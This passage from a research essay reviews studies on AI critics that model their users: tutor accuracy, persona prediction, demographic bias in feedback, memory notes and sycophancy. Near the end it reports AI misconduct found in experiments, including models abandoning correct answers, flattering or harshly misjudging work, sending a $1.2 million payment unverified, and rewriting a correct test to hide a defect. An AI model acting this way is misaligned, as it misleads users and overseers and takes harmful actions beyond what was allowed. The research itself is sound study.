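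Suppose many authors write essays like the one about the drug trial, and each gets comments from a critic who has the editor's brief. In the first group, the critic has only the brief. In the second, the critic also has the author's last essay and the comments on it. In the third, the critic also has *somebody else's* last essay but believes it is the author's. If the second group improves more than the first but no more than the third, knowing the right person would have added nothing. The extra improvement probably came from giving the critic an example to think about, or from giving the authors comments that sounded personal.

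Graders who don't know which comments an author received should score the revisions. They should also score each author's next essay, written without help, because Lu and colleagues' students improved their drafts but did no better on the test. Asking authors which comments they liked wouldn't be enough, as the popularity of the checklists shows.

The trial would have to be large. Lu and colleagues calculated that they needed 350 students to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Knowing the author might well add less than that to what a critic can learn from the essay alone. Detecting an effect of 0.1 with the same reliability would take about 3,100 authors for each pair of groups compared. That is too many for one economics course, but VitalSource's experiment reached 5,596 students in a month.

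## How accurately a critic can know the person

In such a trial, the researchers would give the critic true facts about the author. Critics usually have to infer these facts, and they can be wrong. In the worked example about the essay's readers, a guess had to be right about 72% of the time to be worth following. There will often be a threshold for guesses about an author too, though it will vary from case to case, so it matters how often critics guess correctly.

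### What tutors believe about their students

Tutors ought to be good at judging what a student understands, since they spend an hour or more with one student and can ask whatever they like. Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, tested nursing and biology students who tutored eighth-graders on blood circulation. Twice in each session, the student drew and explained the path of the blood while the tutor drew and explained what they thought the student believed. An equipment failure left 15 pairs to analyse.

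The tutors recognized 82% of the students' correct pictures of the circulation but identified only 15% of the wrong ones. Overall, they were right 53% of the time. These figures imply that about 57% of the students' drawings were correct, so a tutor who assumed that every student understood would have done slightly better.

The tutors noticed 63% of the time when a student didn't know a correct fact, but they detected only 7% of the false ideas that students expressed. Tutors who prompted their students instead of explaining did somewhat better, presumably because they heard more of what the students thought.

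In a fuller analysis, Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) found that tutors overestimate what students correctly understand and underestimate what they misunderstand. Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2010), in *Do Tutors' Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment*, got the same result with 22 German biology students who each tutored a seventh-grader. After about three hours, the seventh-graders took a multiple-choice test in which each wrong option matched a particular misconception, and the tutors predicted their answers. The seventh-graders chose the right answer for 49% of the questions and a misconception for 43%. The tutors had predicted 58% and 26%.

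The remaining answers were "don't know", which the students chose about 8% of the time and the tutors apparently expected about 16%. So the tutors sometimes thought a student didn't know how to answer when the student had a wrong idea of how to. This matters for advice, because a student who has never learned to compare two percentages needs an explanation, while one who has learned a wrong method also needs to hear what is wrong with it.

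Herppich and colleagues found that students of more accurate tutors understood blood circulation better after tutoring (correlation 0.59). They take this as a sign that accurate assessment is important for effective tutoring. But a tutor who assumes that every student understands will be right about those who do, so good students may have made their tutors look perceptive.

Tutors who knew more about the circulatory system also predicted their students' answers better, with a correlation of 0.47. A critic may therefore need to know the subject well to know the person. Someone familiar with common mistakes with percentages is more likely to recognize which one the statistician has made.

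### Whether experience or familiarity helps

*Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) found that biology teachers were not significantly more accurate than university students at judging what the seventh-graders they tutored understood about the circulation. The study compared 21 teachers, who had taught for 13 years on average, with 25 university students. It scored each seventh-grader's mental picture of the circulation from 0 to 11, and scored the tutor's estimate of that picture on the same scale. At the end of the session, the seventh-graders averaged 7.9 and their tutors' estimates averaged 10.1.

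The teachers had two advantages. Their error hardly changed during the session, while the university students overestimated by 1.0 points halfway through and by 2.3 at the end. The more confident teachers were also more accurate, but the university students' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. A critic who can tell when a guess is unreliable can ignore it, so that ability may be more useful than a small gain in accuracy. Both groups felt more accurate by the end of the session, although on average neither had improved significantly.

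A session of about three hours may not be a fair test of what teachers learn about their pupils over a year. In earlier research that Herppich and colleagues summarize, classroom teachers ranked their pupils fairly well but often overestimated how well a pupil would perform.

A little familiarity with the person does improve accuracy. In *Accuracy of Tutors' Assessments of their Students by Tutoring Context*, Siler and VanLehn (2003) had 80 science and engineering students tutor others in physics, either face to face or by typed messages. Half of the tutors stayed with one student, and half taught four students in turn. Before the last part of the session, the tutors predicted which concepts their student would know and how the student would fill in a questionnaire about motivation. Tutors who changed students made these predictions about someone they hadn't taught yet, so the experiment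 compares roughly an hour's acquaintance with none.

Tutors who had stayed with one student were better at predicting which concepts that student knew. On the questionnaire's seven-point scale, their predictions were off by about 1.3 points per statement, compared with 1.6 or 1.7 for the other tutors. But they still overestimated how many concepts the student knew, and their estimates were not significantly closer than those of tutors who had never taught the student.

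Seeing and hearing the student didn't seem to help tutors judge them. Among tutors who stayed with one student, ratings of the student's overall ability correlated with test scores at 0.69 when they tutored by typed message and 0.27 when they tutored face to face. That difference could easily be chance, but Siler and VanLehn found no clear advantage for face-to-face tutors, even in judging motivation. This is mildly encouraging for critics who work only from text, as most AI systems do.

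A critic's accuracy also depends on what the critic asks. *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring* analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students taught undergraduates about research methods. The quality of the undergraduates' answers was the best guide to what they understood, and their replies to questions like "Do you understand?" were very misleading. A colleague who wonders whether the statistician can compare two percentages would learn more by asking to see it done than by asking whether the statistician knows how.

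### Whether language models can predict what a person will think

Language models seem to share the tutors' weakness. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) reports that they have more trouble identifying reasoning that contains a misconception than identifying correct reasoning. Much of the other research on AI tests whether a model can predict a person's opinions and preferences. Predicting these is a different skill from knowing what the person understands, but a critic would need it to choose comments that suit the author's tastes.

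*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) reports an early test in which models read a description of a real person and predicted which of two responses that person would choose. GPT-4 did best, with an average accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. One easy set of questions, in which one of the two responses plainly matched the description, raised that average. GPT-4 was right only 64% of the time about answers to opinion surveys and 59% about reactions to upsetting news articles.

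Dong and colleagues put much of the blame on the descriptions. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, reveals very little about what they like to drink. Given the same descriptions, GPT-4 answered 62% of 300 survey questions correctly and a majority vote of three people answered 63% correctly, so a cleverer model might not have helped much.

GPT-4's ratings of its own certainty partly indicated when it lacked the information it needed. When it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, its answers to the survey questions were right about 80% of the time, but it gave ratings that high on only about 16% of the questions. A critic that used a model of the person only when it was this certain would make fewer mistakes, but it would usually have to judge without one.

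In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) gave newer models much more information about the user. They built MyScholarQA, a research assistant that reads papers the user has chosen, writes a profile of the user, suggests ways to tailor a report to that profile, and then writes the report. Twenty-one computer science researchers tried it on their own questions and were satisfied with 73% of what it produced.

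The profiles often misused the terms of the user's field, or presented something that applied to only some of the papers as true of the user in general. This is the same kind of error as ChatGPT's note that a user likes Nirvana. The profiles also presented conventions of a whole field, such as listing a paper's contributions, as traits of the user.

Balepur and colleagues then tested whether LLM judges could have caught these problems. They matched each item that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. Four LLM judges had the same material as the users, plus six examples, and none was significantly more accurate than that. A better prompt or more training might change this, although varying the number of examples made little difference.

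A critic that accurately predicts how satisfied people will be might still not be a good critic, because people can like feedback that helps them less, as the students in Furuhashi and colleagues' study did.

A more promising approach is to give the model a person's own past judgements. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, had 32 trained annotators compare chatbots' answers and later explain their choices aloud. Models predicted an annotator's new judgements up to 9.9 percentage points better when given one to eight of that annotator's earlier judgements as examples than with none. This was the largest gain across many combinations of models and data, so the typical gain was smaller.

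The annotators' explanations helped most. Records of how they had used the screen often made the predictions worse, so more data about a person can be counterproductive. For a critic of essays, the closest equivalent to the explanations would be the author's reasons for accepting or rejecting earlier comments. A note from the statistician saying "I kept the formula because the editor asked for it" would be more useful than a profile listing "values rigour".

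### What models do with partial information

An AI system with memory usually knows some relevant facts about a user but not others. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) tested what models do in this situation. They invented 10 people and wrote 30 requests for advice, such as how to start training for a marathon. Five models answered each request for each person, with and without a memory, which was a short summary of the person's age, circumstances, roles and health.

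GPT-5.2 scored the answers. It could see the person's full profile and a list of the facts that a safe and well-fitted answer should use or ask about. Litvak and Liu also tested a remedy, a list of things the model might not know about the person. These are the averages over the five models:

| Measure | No memory | Memory | Memory and list of unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
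| Fit to the person (1–5) | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Harmful advice | 14.3% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| Sycophancy | 15.5% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| Invented or false personal facts | 0.3% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Gaps in its knowledge that the model pointed out, per answer | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

Memory improved the advice in several ways, including by reducing sycophancy, which Litvak and Liu define as helping with a plan without raising a relevant concern. In other studies, however, memory has made models more sycophantic.

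But memory also led the models to make things up more often. Without it, between 0% and 1% of each model's answers contained an invented or false fact about the person; with it, between 3.7% and 11.7% did. Every model also pointed out fewer gaps in its information. One of the fictional people, Amara, has occasional chest tightness. Claude Sonnet 4 had this in its memory, but it enthusiastically recommended marathon training to relieve her stress and never mentioned a possible heart problem.

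Litvak and Liu gave Claude Sonnet 4 between a quarter and all of a person's profile. Between 3% and 5% of its answers contained invented or false facts, and that rate did not clearly fall as the model received more of the profile.

The list of unknowns has six headings: body, timeline, stakes, history, roles and inner life. Under each heading, the prompt gives the known facts or marks the entry as unknown. It also tells the model to name missing facts and ask whether they matter. With the list, the models invented fewer facts and pointed out about twice as many gaps.

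Usefulness fell by about 0.2 points, because the models asked questions when they could have been giving advice. To see whether the questions helped, Litvak and Liu answered Claude Sonnet 4's questions from the profiles and let it reply again. Its usefulness was then 3.67 with memory and the list, and 3.61 with memory alone. The loss had disappeared, though the difference is too small to be much of an advantage.

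It is less clear why the list works. Unlike the prompt with memory alone, the prompt with the list included an instruction to "optimize for the real person's long-term wellbeing", and some of the improvement in safety may have come from that instruction. The headings seem to matter little for noticing gaps. In a test without memory, Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out 2.6 gaps per answer with an ordinary prompt, 5.8 with the full list, and 5.6 when neutral labels replaced the headings. A plain instruction to think about what is missing and ask about it might do nearly as well.

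The size of the increase in invented facts is also uncertain. When Claude Sonnet 4 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, it marked 8% to 11% of answers without memory as containing invented or false facts, and 12% to 19% of answers with it. Both judges' scores show that memory makes the problem worse, but they differ on how common it was without memory.

The people in this study were invented, and they wanted advice about their lives, not comments on their work. But the same thing could easily happen to a critic. An AI system with a note that the statistician teaches undergraduates might assume they are used to explaining things to beginners, and never ask whether they have written for a newspaper.

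### Knowing an individual and applying a stereotype

Herppich and colleagues explain the tutors' errors using Nickerson's 1999 theory of how people estimate what someone else knows. In this theory, people start from their own knowledge, adjust for the groups the other person belongs to, and adjust again as they learn about the individual. The tutors seem to have stayed too close to their own knowledge. Language models often seem to adjust for the group but not for the individual.

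*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested this by asking models to answer questions as particular people would. Their accuracy was 0.748 with detailed information about each person and 0.746 with only demographic information, while random answers would score 0.629. The details did improve the correlation between the models' answers and people's real ones. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found something similar with personality questionnaires, where models often stayed close to how people in general answer, which can produce a low average error without any knowledge of the individual.

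Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) showed in *Marked Pedagogies* that information about a student's group can change the criticism a model gives. They asked four models to comment, as a middle-school English teacher, on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. They then added a sentence about the student to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American", and asked for comments on the same essays again. Since the essays were identical, any consistent change in the comments had to come from the label.

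To find such changes, Tan and colleagues compared how often each word appeared with and without a label, or with two contrasting labels. If a word makes up a share *p* of the comments with one label and a share *q* of the comments it is compared with, its log-odds ratio is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − log(*q* / (1 − *q*))

This is positive when the label makes the word more common and negative when it makes the word rarer. A rare word can get a large ratio by chance, so they pulled each estimate towards the word's frequency in both sets of comments combined, then divided it by its statistical uncertainty. They discarded words about the essay topics and kept those that differed significantly in more than one model's comments. For each label, they listed the 20 words whose use had increased most reliably. Some of the changes were:

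| Label | More common | Rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with White) | great, powerful, perspective, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic (compared with White) | English, vocabulary, family, cultural | evidence, reasoning, claim, error |
| English language learner (compared with no label) | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning, detail |
| Learning disability (compared with no label) | great, try, easier, shorter | reasoning, analysis, specific, vague |

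Students labelled Black or learning-disabled got more praise and less substantive criticism. Comments for students labelled Hispanic often resembled those for language learners, as if the label meant that the student's English was weak. One comment told a student labelled Asian to capitalize "I" to show self-respect.

The 20 words for the Black label rose from 1.0% to 2.9% of the words that Tan and colleagues counted, and those for language learners rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. Some increase was inevitable, because they had chosen these words for being more common with the label, but these are large changes for one sentence in the prompt to cause. Labelling a student White also raised the words for the Black label by about a third, so any mention of race seems to lead to some talk of identity.

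A critic is more likely to see a student's name than an explicit label. When Tan and colleagues used names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead of labels, some of the same changes appeared, but they were smaller and less consistent. All four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama) date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. Word counts also don't measure whether the altered comments would have led to worse revisions.

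An accurate label for a person can still lead to stereotyping. A student may really be learning English, but two identical essays contain the same spelling mistakes, and the critic can see them without knowing who wrote which. The label might be a good reason to explain a grammar rule more fully, but not to stop asking for evidence.

Knowledge about groups can still be useful. Yeager and colleagues drew on it in their message, but they left the criticism in place and assumed nothing about how well a particular student wrote.

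People can also rely less on group information when they have a reason to. In an experiment that Herppich and colleagues describe, teachers who only had to form an impression of an imaginary pupil paid most attention to stereotypical information. When they believed they had to make an important recommendation, they paid most attention to information about the individual. University students did not shift their attention in this way.

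An AI system can also infer labels that nobody gave it. While checking profiles of simulated users, Balepur and colleagues found one that described the author as possibly not a native English speaker because of some awkward phrasing. If a system stored that guess and used it when commenting on the author's next paper, it might correct the grammar and neglect the argument, as the models in *Marked Pedagogies* did with language learners.

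A critic of the drug-trial essay may believe that statisticians can't write for the public. That is a claim about a group, and the critic can read the essay to find out whether it is true of this statistician.

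## Whether knowing the person biases the verdict

Even true beliefs about the statistician can bias a critic's verdict. A critic who knows that harsh reviews of the last essay upset the statistician has a good reason to choose gentler words. But the critic may also start to find the derivation shorter, which this knowledge does nothing to justify.

In the worked example about the essay's readers, knowing which kind of statistician wrote the essay was worth 0.5 per comment. If that knowledge also biased the verdict, and the bias reduced the value of each comment by more than 0.5, the critic would be better off without the knowledge.

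Human critics can be biased in this way. The reviewers who saw Vernon Smith's name were impressed by his reputation. Recent research on language models mostly examines a different bias, which is giving authors the verdict they seem to want.

### One added sentence

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI assistants' feedback on a text changes with what the user says about it. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to like the text, to have written it, to dislike it, or not to have written it. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones.

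The share of texts that got more positive comments is the *feedback positivity* of the added sentence. Feedback sycophancy is then a difference, averaged over the kinds of text:

positivity when the user seems to favour the text − positivity when the user seems to disfavour it

A critic who considered only the text would score about zero. The assistants consistently praised a text more when the user liked it or had written it, and criticized it more when the user disliked it.

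This measure counts how often the comments became more positive but not by how much. It also mixes the verdict with the delivery, because "Nice work, but line three is wrong" is more positive than "Line three is wrong" but contains the same verdict. But other tests in the paper show that verdicts did change. When a user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?", the assistants often gave it up, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

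Sharma and colleagues traced part of the problem to training. Companies train assistants on people's choices between pairs of responses, so an assistant learns to produce what people tend to choose. The researchers used GPT-4 to label 15,000 such pairs for 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's views, and then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people preferred a response. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised it, so people seem to want both truth and agreement, which an assistant can't provide when the user is wrong.

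All five assistants are now very old. The test also involved hardly any modeling of the person, since "I really like this poem" is an opinion about the poem. Newer studies give models much more information about the person.

### Two weeks of conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected conversations between 38 students at American colleges and a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini. Over two weeks, the students asked it their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave several models these conversations, or a memory profile distilled from them, and looked for two kinds of sycophancy.

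Agreement sycophancy means being too agreeable or flattering. To measure it, Jain and colleagues used ten stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. A model's answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 81% of the time.

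| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with real conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

The memory profiles had large effects on three of the five models, but two other results make it doubtful that these models flattered people because of the personal information in the profiles.

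Jain and colleagues also filled the context with conversations unrelated to the user, mostly factual questions and writing tasks. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The Llama figures are less reliable because that model often produced gibberish in long contexts, and they had to discard those cases. They also asked Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini to describe each student's personality, and had the students rate the descriptions. Models that understood a student better were not significantly more agreeable.

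The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile. If so, a critic told to "take this author into account" might judge the author's work leniently whatever the notes about the author contained.

Perspective sycophancy means reflecting the user's viewpoint too closely. Here the students read explanations of ten political topics and rated how similar each was to their own views, from 1 to 4. Having the conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations between a quarter and half a point closer to their own views than when it had inferred nothing.

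This second kind of sycophancy does depend on knowing the person. It is also harder to call a fault, because an explanation can suit a reader's politics and still be accurate, and the ratings can't show when it matches those politics too closely. For the drug-trial essay, the equivalent would be a critic who knows that the statistician believes in the drug and so calls a doubtful figure "promising", even without praising the essay.

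### Advisers and debating partners

Kelley and Riedl separated warmth from agreement more carefully in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026). They tested nine models on five sets of questions. GPT-4o wrote 500 short descriptions of imaginary users, with randomly chosen ages, jobs, incomes and personalities. Each model answered the same question with and without a description, and another model judged which answer had more of a given quality. If the description made no difference, the personalized answer would win half the time.

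| Setting | Quality | How often the personalized answer had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 66% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of how the user framed the problem | 27% |
| Moral judgement | Emotional validation | 64% |
| Moral judgement | Blame assigned to the user | 50% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's position | 70% |

Personalized answers were warmer in both kinds of advice, though not for every model. The models still blamed users about as much as before, and when giving personal advice they challenged the user's view of the problem more often. Kelley and Riedl think this is because a description of the user gives an adviser grounds for a different diagnosis. In debates, where the user only declared strong agreement or disagreement, the models conceded more when their replies were personalized.

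Personalization seems to make a model more independent as an adviser and less independent as a debating partner. But part of this contrast may come from how independence was measured. Kelley and Riedl counted words like "might" and "perhaps" as a matter of tone in the advice settings, but in the debates their judge treated the same words as signs of openness to the user's position. A model that only became more tentative would therefore look less independent in debates, even though its measured independence as an adviser would not change.

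They also ran ten-round debates, which avoid this problem because the judge had to decide whether the model had reversed its position. Only one model, Qwen3 235B, was used, and it played both sides. A description of the opponent did not make it reverse significantly more often. It did reverse more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, with stories about family and work. But those opponents also made different arguments, so this may show that personal stories persuade the model, not that knowing the opponent biases it.

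In a similar test, a simulated user had a long-term goal and kept insisting on something that would undermine it. Again, the personal stories made the model give in more often, but the description alone did not. Authors also insist on things that would undermine their goals. The statistician, for example, may want to become a good writer for the public and also want to hear that the algebra can stay.

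A control experiment makes it less likely that the effects came just from a longer prompt. Qwen3's openness in debate didn't change when a paragraph about the history and geography of Washington, DC, replaced the description of the user. One or two sentences giving the user's age, gender, education and work were enough to increase it. This differs from what Jain and colleagues found with unrelated conversations, but a paragraph is much shorter than two weeks of chat.

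When users said they strongly believed a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, the models sometimes gave in, but adding a description of the user had no systematic effect. That is reassuring about the arithmetic in the drug-trial essay, which has a right answer, but less so about whether the derivation is too long, which is a matter of judgement.

### What the notes leave out

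A memory system usually extracts short notes from conversations, rather than keeping them whole, and gives the notes to the model later. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared such notes with whole conversations and found that the notes were much worse.

The study used questions with agreed answers, some about science and medicine and others about everyday morality. For each question, language models wrote a conversation in which a user expressed a mistaken belief that would lead to a particular wrong answer. A model then answered the question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with notes made by one of three commercial memory systems: Mem0, MemOS and Zep.

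Let *y*⁰ be the model's answer without any context and *y* its answer with it. Bensal and colleagues measured

P(*y* = the user's wrong answer | *y*⁰ = the right answer)

which is how often a model that knew better switched to what the user believed. On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 6% of the time when it had the whole conversation, 18% with Zep's notes and 41% with Mem0's. On the science questions, it went from 1% to between 3% and 4%.

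The notes tended to record what the user had said and omit the assistant's reply. If a user defended a bad idea and the assistant explained why it was bad, the note might contain only the idea. Mem0's results support this explanation. The rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (44%) or criticized it (42%). It fell to 7% when the user admitted the mistake, presumably because the notes included the admission.

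Summaries that included both sides of the conversation led to fewer switches than the notes did, however short the summaries were, so shortness wasn't the main problem. Even the full conversation produced more switches when the prompt presented it as a memory than when the prompt was minimal (21% against 13% on the moral questions), perhaps because calling it a memory made it seem more authoritative.

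Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0. To check that a remedy didn't make the memory useless, they also tested how well the model could answer questions about long past conversations.

| What the model received | Switched to the user's wrong answer (moral questions) | Correct on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0's notes | 41% | 73.6% |
| The notes and a warning that they might contain misconceptions | 27% | 72.6% |
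| Notes taken from both sides of the conversation | 20% | 75.2% |
| A summary of both sides | 13% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best, though it still led to about twice as many switches as the full conversation. Neither of the better remedies is ready to use. To get Mem0 to take notes on the assistant's replies, Bensal and colleagues labelled those replies as the user's, so the notes often attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user. The summaries had no way to resolve contradictions between old and new information, which would become a problem as they accumulated.

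The same memory systems can also help. When the user's belief was right and the model had been wrong, notes from Mem0 and MemOS corrected the model on about 87% of the moral questions. But a system that passes on the user's beliefs is only as reliable as those beliefs, so it is little help to someone who wants a second opinion.

Notes can also make a belief look firmer than it was. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, a 2026 paper on assistants that write their own notes, reports that in 39% of runs the note gave a user's claim more authority than the user had given it. If the statistician remarks that readers probably like formulas, the assistant might record this as a fact.

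### A request for kindness

The notes in those experiments did harm by passing on the user's claims. In a critic's memory, the more common danger may be a note that contains only a reasonable request about how to treat someone.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied requests like this in five of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet-4.6, Sonnet-5, Opus-4.7, Opus-4.8 and Fable-5) and repeated the tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

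Each experiment began with a conversation in which the model could save a note about the user. In some conversations, the user had just suffered something painful, such as losing a job or a pet, and asked for kindness instead of advice. The user also mentioned a hobby, such as cooking, in which criticism hurt. In other conversations, the user had failed an exam or had another setback because earlier feedback had not pointed out errors. These users were tired of being reassured and wanted rigor.

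The model then started a new session with its own note loaded, and judged unrelated work that the user claimed to have written. The work included 992 incorrect maths solutions, 296 arguments containing fallacies, 40 sound arguments, and pairs of poems in which the user had written either the weaker or the stronger one. These are some of the results:

| Note | What the model did | Model | Without the note | With the note |
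|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Preferred the user's weaker poem | Sonnet-4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Kindness | Missed an error in the user's maths | Sonnet-4.6 | 22% | 29% |
| Kindness | Missed a fallacy in the user's argument | Sonnet-4.6 | 21% | 26% |
| Rigor | Claimed to find a flaw in the user's sound argument | Opus-4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
| Rigor | Preferred the user's stronger poem | Opus-4.7 | 55% | 24% |

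In one example, a user who had failed an exam asked for kindness and mentioned an old bike they were repairing. The user added that someone pointing out everything wrong with the bike "would just about finish me off". Opus-4.7 saved a note. Later it reviewed a solution to a card problem that claimed 66/1326 equals 12/221, when it equals 11/221. Without a note, Opus-4.7 missed the error in 2 of 10 attempts. With notes from requests for kindness, it missed the error with 9 of 10 notes, and one reply called the solution "clean and correct".

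For every Claude model, the kindness notes had the largest effect on the verdicts about poems. This is partly because the models had to answer with a single letter, A or B, so they could express kindness only through the verdict. With a paragraph, they could have praised an image in one poem and still said that the other poem was better. The models could include kindness in their comments on maths and arguments, and there the effects were smaller and not significant for every model. Still, a wish about how feedback is delivered should not have affected those verdicts at all.

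The rigor notes biased judgements more consistently. They moved judgements against the user in all 15 comparisons for the Claude models, whereas kindness notes moved them significantly in the user's favour in 14 out of 20. With a rigor note, four of the five Claude models reported flaws in nearly half or more of the sound arguments. GPT-5.6's judgements also moved against the user, but only slightly.

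The difference may lie in what the notes contained. About 92% of rigor notes included an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with 48% of kindness notes. In one example, Opus-4.7 reviewed a business argument that a company could serve old and new customers at once. Without a note, it praised the author for rejecting a false choice. With a rigor note that included a rule to flag any leap, vague claim or unstated assumption, it accused the author of attacking a straw man, because nobody had proposed that choice.

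There were only 40 sound arguments, and language models judged both whether they were sound and whether the reviews found fault with them. The results for olympiad proofs don't depend on such judges, because the proofs came with reference grades. The models graded each proof as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct. Rigor notes made all five Claude models grade strong proofs lower. The drop was largest for Opus-4.8, at 0.21 of a grade, which is like marking one strong proof in five a full grade too low. This effect is much smaller than the one on arguments, but it would still matter to a student whose proof was marked down.

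A user's request for strict criticism doesn't make a sound argument unsound. At most, it gives the critic a reason to check more carefully, mention smaller faults and leave out the compliments. This is true even if the user wants the same rigor in the next session, as someone might argue in defense of the model's applying the note. In one of the examples, the user had asked for blunt criticism of a whole stack of arguments, which could reasonably include a proof. A critic who checks the proof carefully and finds no fault should report finding none.

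Knowing the person can make a verdict too harsh as well as too lenient, so making a critic harsher does not fix flattery. A statistician tired of empty praise might tell an AI system to be ruthless about one essay. If the system remembers this as a general rule, the next essay may lose a derivation that specialists need.

### How a request becomes a rule

Liang and colleagues call this failure overgeneralization and distinguish two ways it can happen. A model may write a note that is broader than what the user asked for. It may also apply a note to cases its wording doesn't cover.

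They define two kinds of overgeneralization using sets of situations. Let *H* be the original conversation, *m* the memory of it, sc(*H*) the situations in which the user's request really applies, and sc(*m*) the situations the memory covers as written. If sc(*m*) contains situations outside sc(*H*), the model overgeneralized when writing the memory. If the model acts on the memory in a situation outside both sets, it overgeneralized when reading it.

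Their minimal example is a request to act directly, without checking first. This is fine in the original context, *c*₀, and harmful everywhere else. A note can keep the context or lose it:

*m*_full = (act, *c*₀)

*m*_gist = (act, ·)

A model that follows the full note exactly will act directly only in *c*₀ and do no harm. If it follows the shorter note exactly, it will act directly everywhere, so it does harm with probability P(*x* ≠ *c*₀), where *x* is the situation it meets next. For example, the full note might be "go easy on the bike tonight" and the shorter one "go easy", which is still correct for the bike but omits the condition. If one later conversation in ten resembles that night, a model that follows the shorter note will be wrongly lenient in the other nine.

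Writing the condition down could help, but a model can still ignore it. In the card example, the part of Opus-4.7's note that Liang and colleagues print tells the model to lead with warmth when the user is "venting or hurting". A user who asks for comments on a probability calculation is not obviously doing either.

The judging experiments used only notes, so they can't show how much harm each kind of overgeneralization did. Liang and colleagues have better evidence from other experiments, in which users told a model not to ask for confirmation before small chores such as deleting a file, then later gave it a much riskier task. In one case, the model sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account without asking.

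About 93% of the notes from these chores were broader than the instruction. Some models received the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note. A transcript can't exaggerate what the user said, so any harm it causes must come from how the model reads it. With transcripts, Sonnet-4.6 and Opus-4.7 took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases, depending on the task. With notes the range was 35% to 81%, and without any memory it was below 1%. Models therefore overgeneralize both when they write notes and when they read what is in memory, at least with permissions.

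The balance can be very different in other tasks. After models had learned to repair out-of-date software tests, Sonnet-5's notes led it to rewrite a correct test and hide a defect in 82% of cases, compared with under 1% when it used transcripts of the same repairs.

Liang and colleagues propose several remedies but haven't tested them. Developers could train models to record the task and occasion along with the request. The software around a model could store each memory with its scope and ask the user before relying on it for anything irreversible. Models could also learn to treat a remembered preference as evidence instead of an instruction when the stakes are high.

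Some of their results suggest that better notes won't be enough. Narrow-sounding permission notes led to unsafe actions in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower permission notes than the Claude models did, but these still made it less careful. Adding enough unrelated facts about the user, such as an interest in gardening, reduced the problem for Sonnet-4.6, but most other models showed no consistent improvement. Remedies have to be judged by what the model does, because notes that look safe can still lead to unsafe actions.

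It is also unclear how common the problem is. The experiments show that a sincere request for kindness can corrupt a verdict, but Liang and colleagues wrote the users' messages themselves, chose later tasks where the notes shouldn't apply, and loaded the notes into every session. A commercial system may have hundreds of notes and retrieve only a few.

### Why the studies disagree

Litvak and Liu, whose experiment with invented people was described earlier, found that memory made models less sycophantic. Jain and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Both can be right because the two teams measured different things and gave the models different kinds of information.

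| Study | What the model knew about the user | What counted as bias | Effect of knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak and Liu | Circumstances, roles and health | Helping with a plan without raising a relevant concern | Less bias |
| Jain and colleagues | Two weeks of conversations, or a profile | Not hinting that the user was in the wrong | More bias in four of five models |
| Kelley and Riedl | Age, work and personality | Accepting the user's framing or position | Less in personal advice, more in debate |
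| Bensal and colleagues | A mistaken belief | Switching to the wrong answer | More bias |
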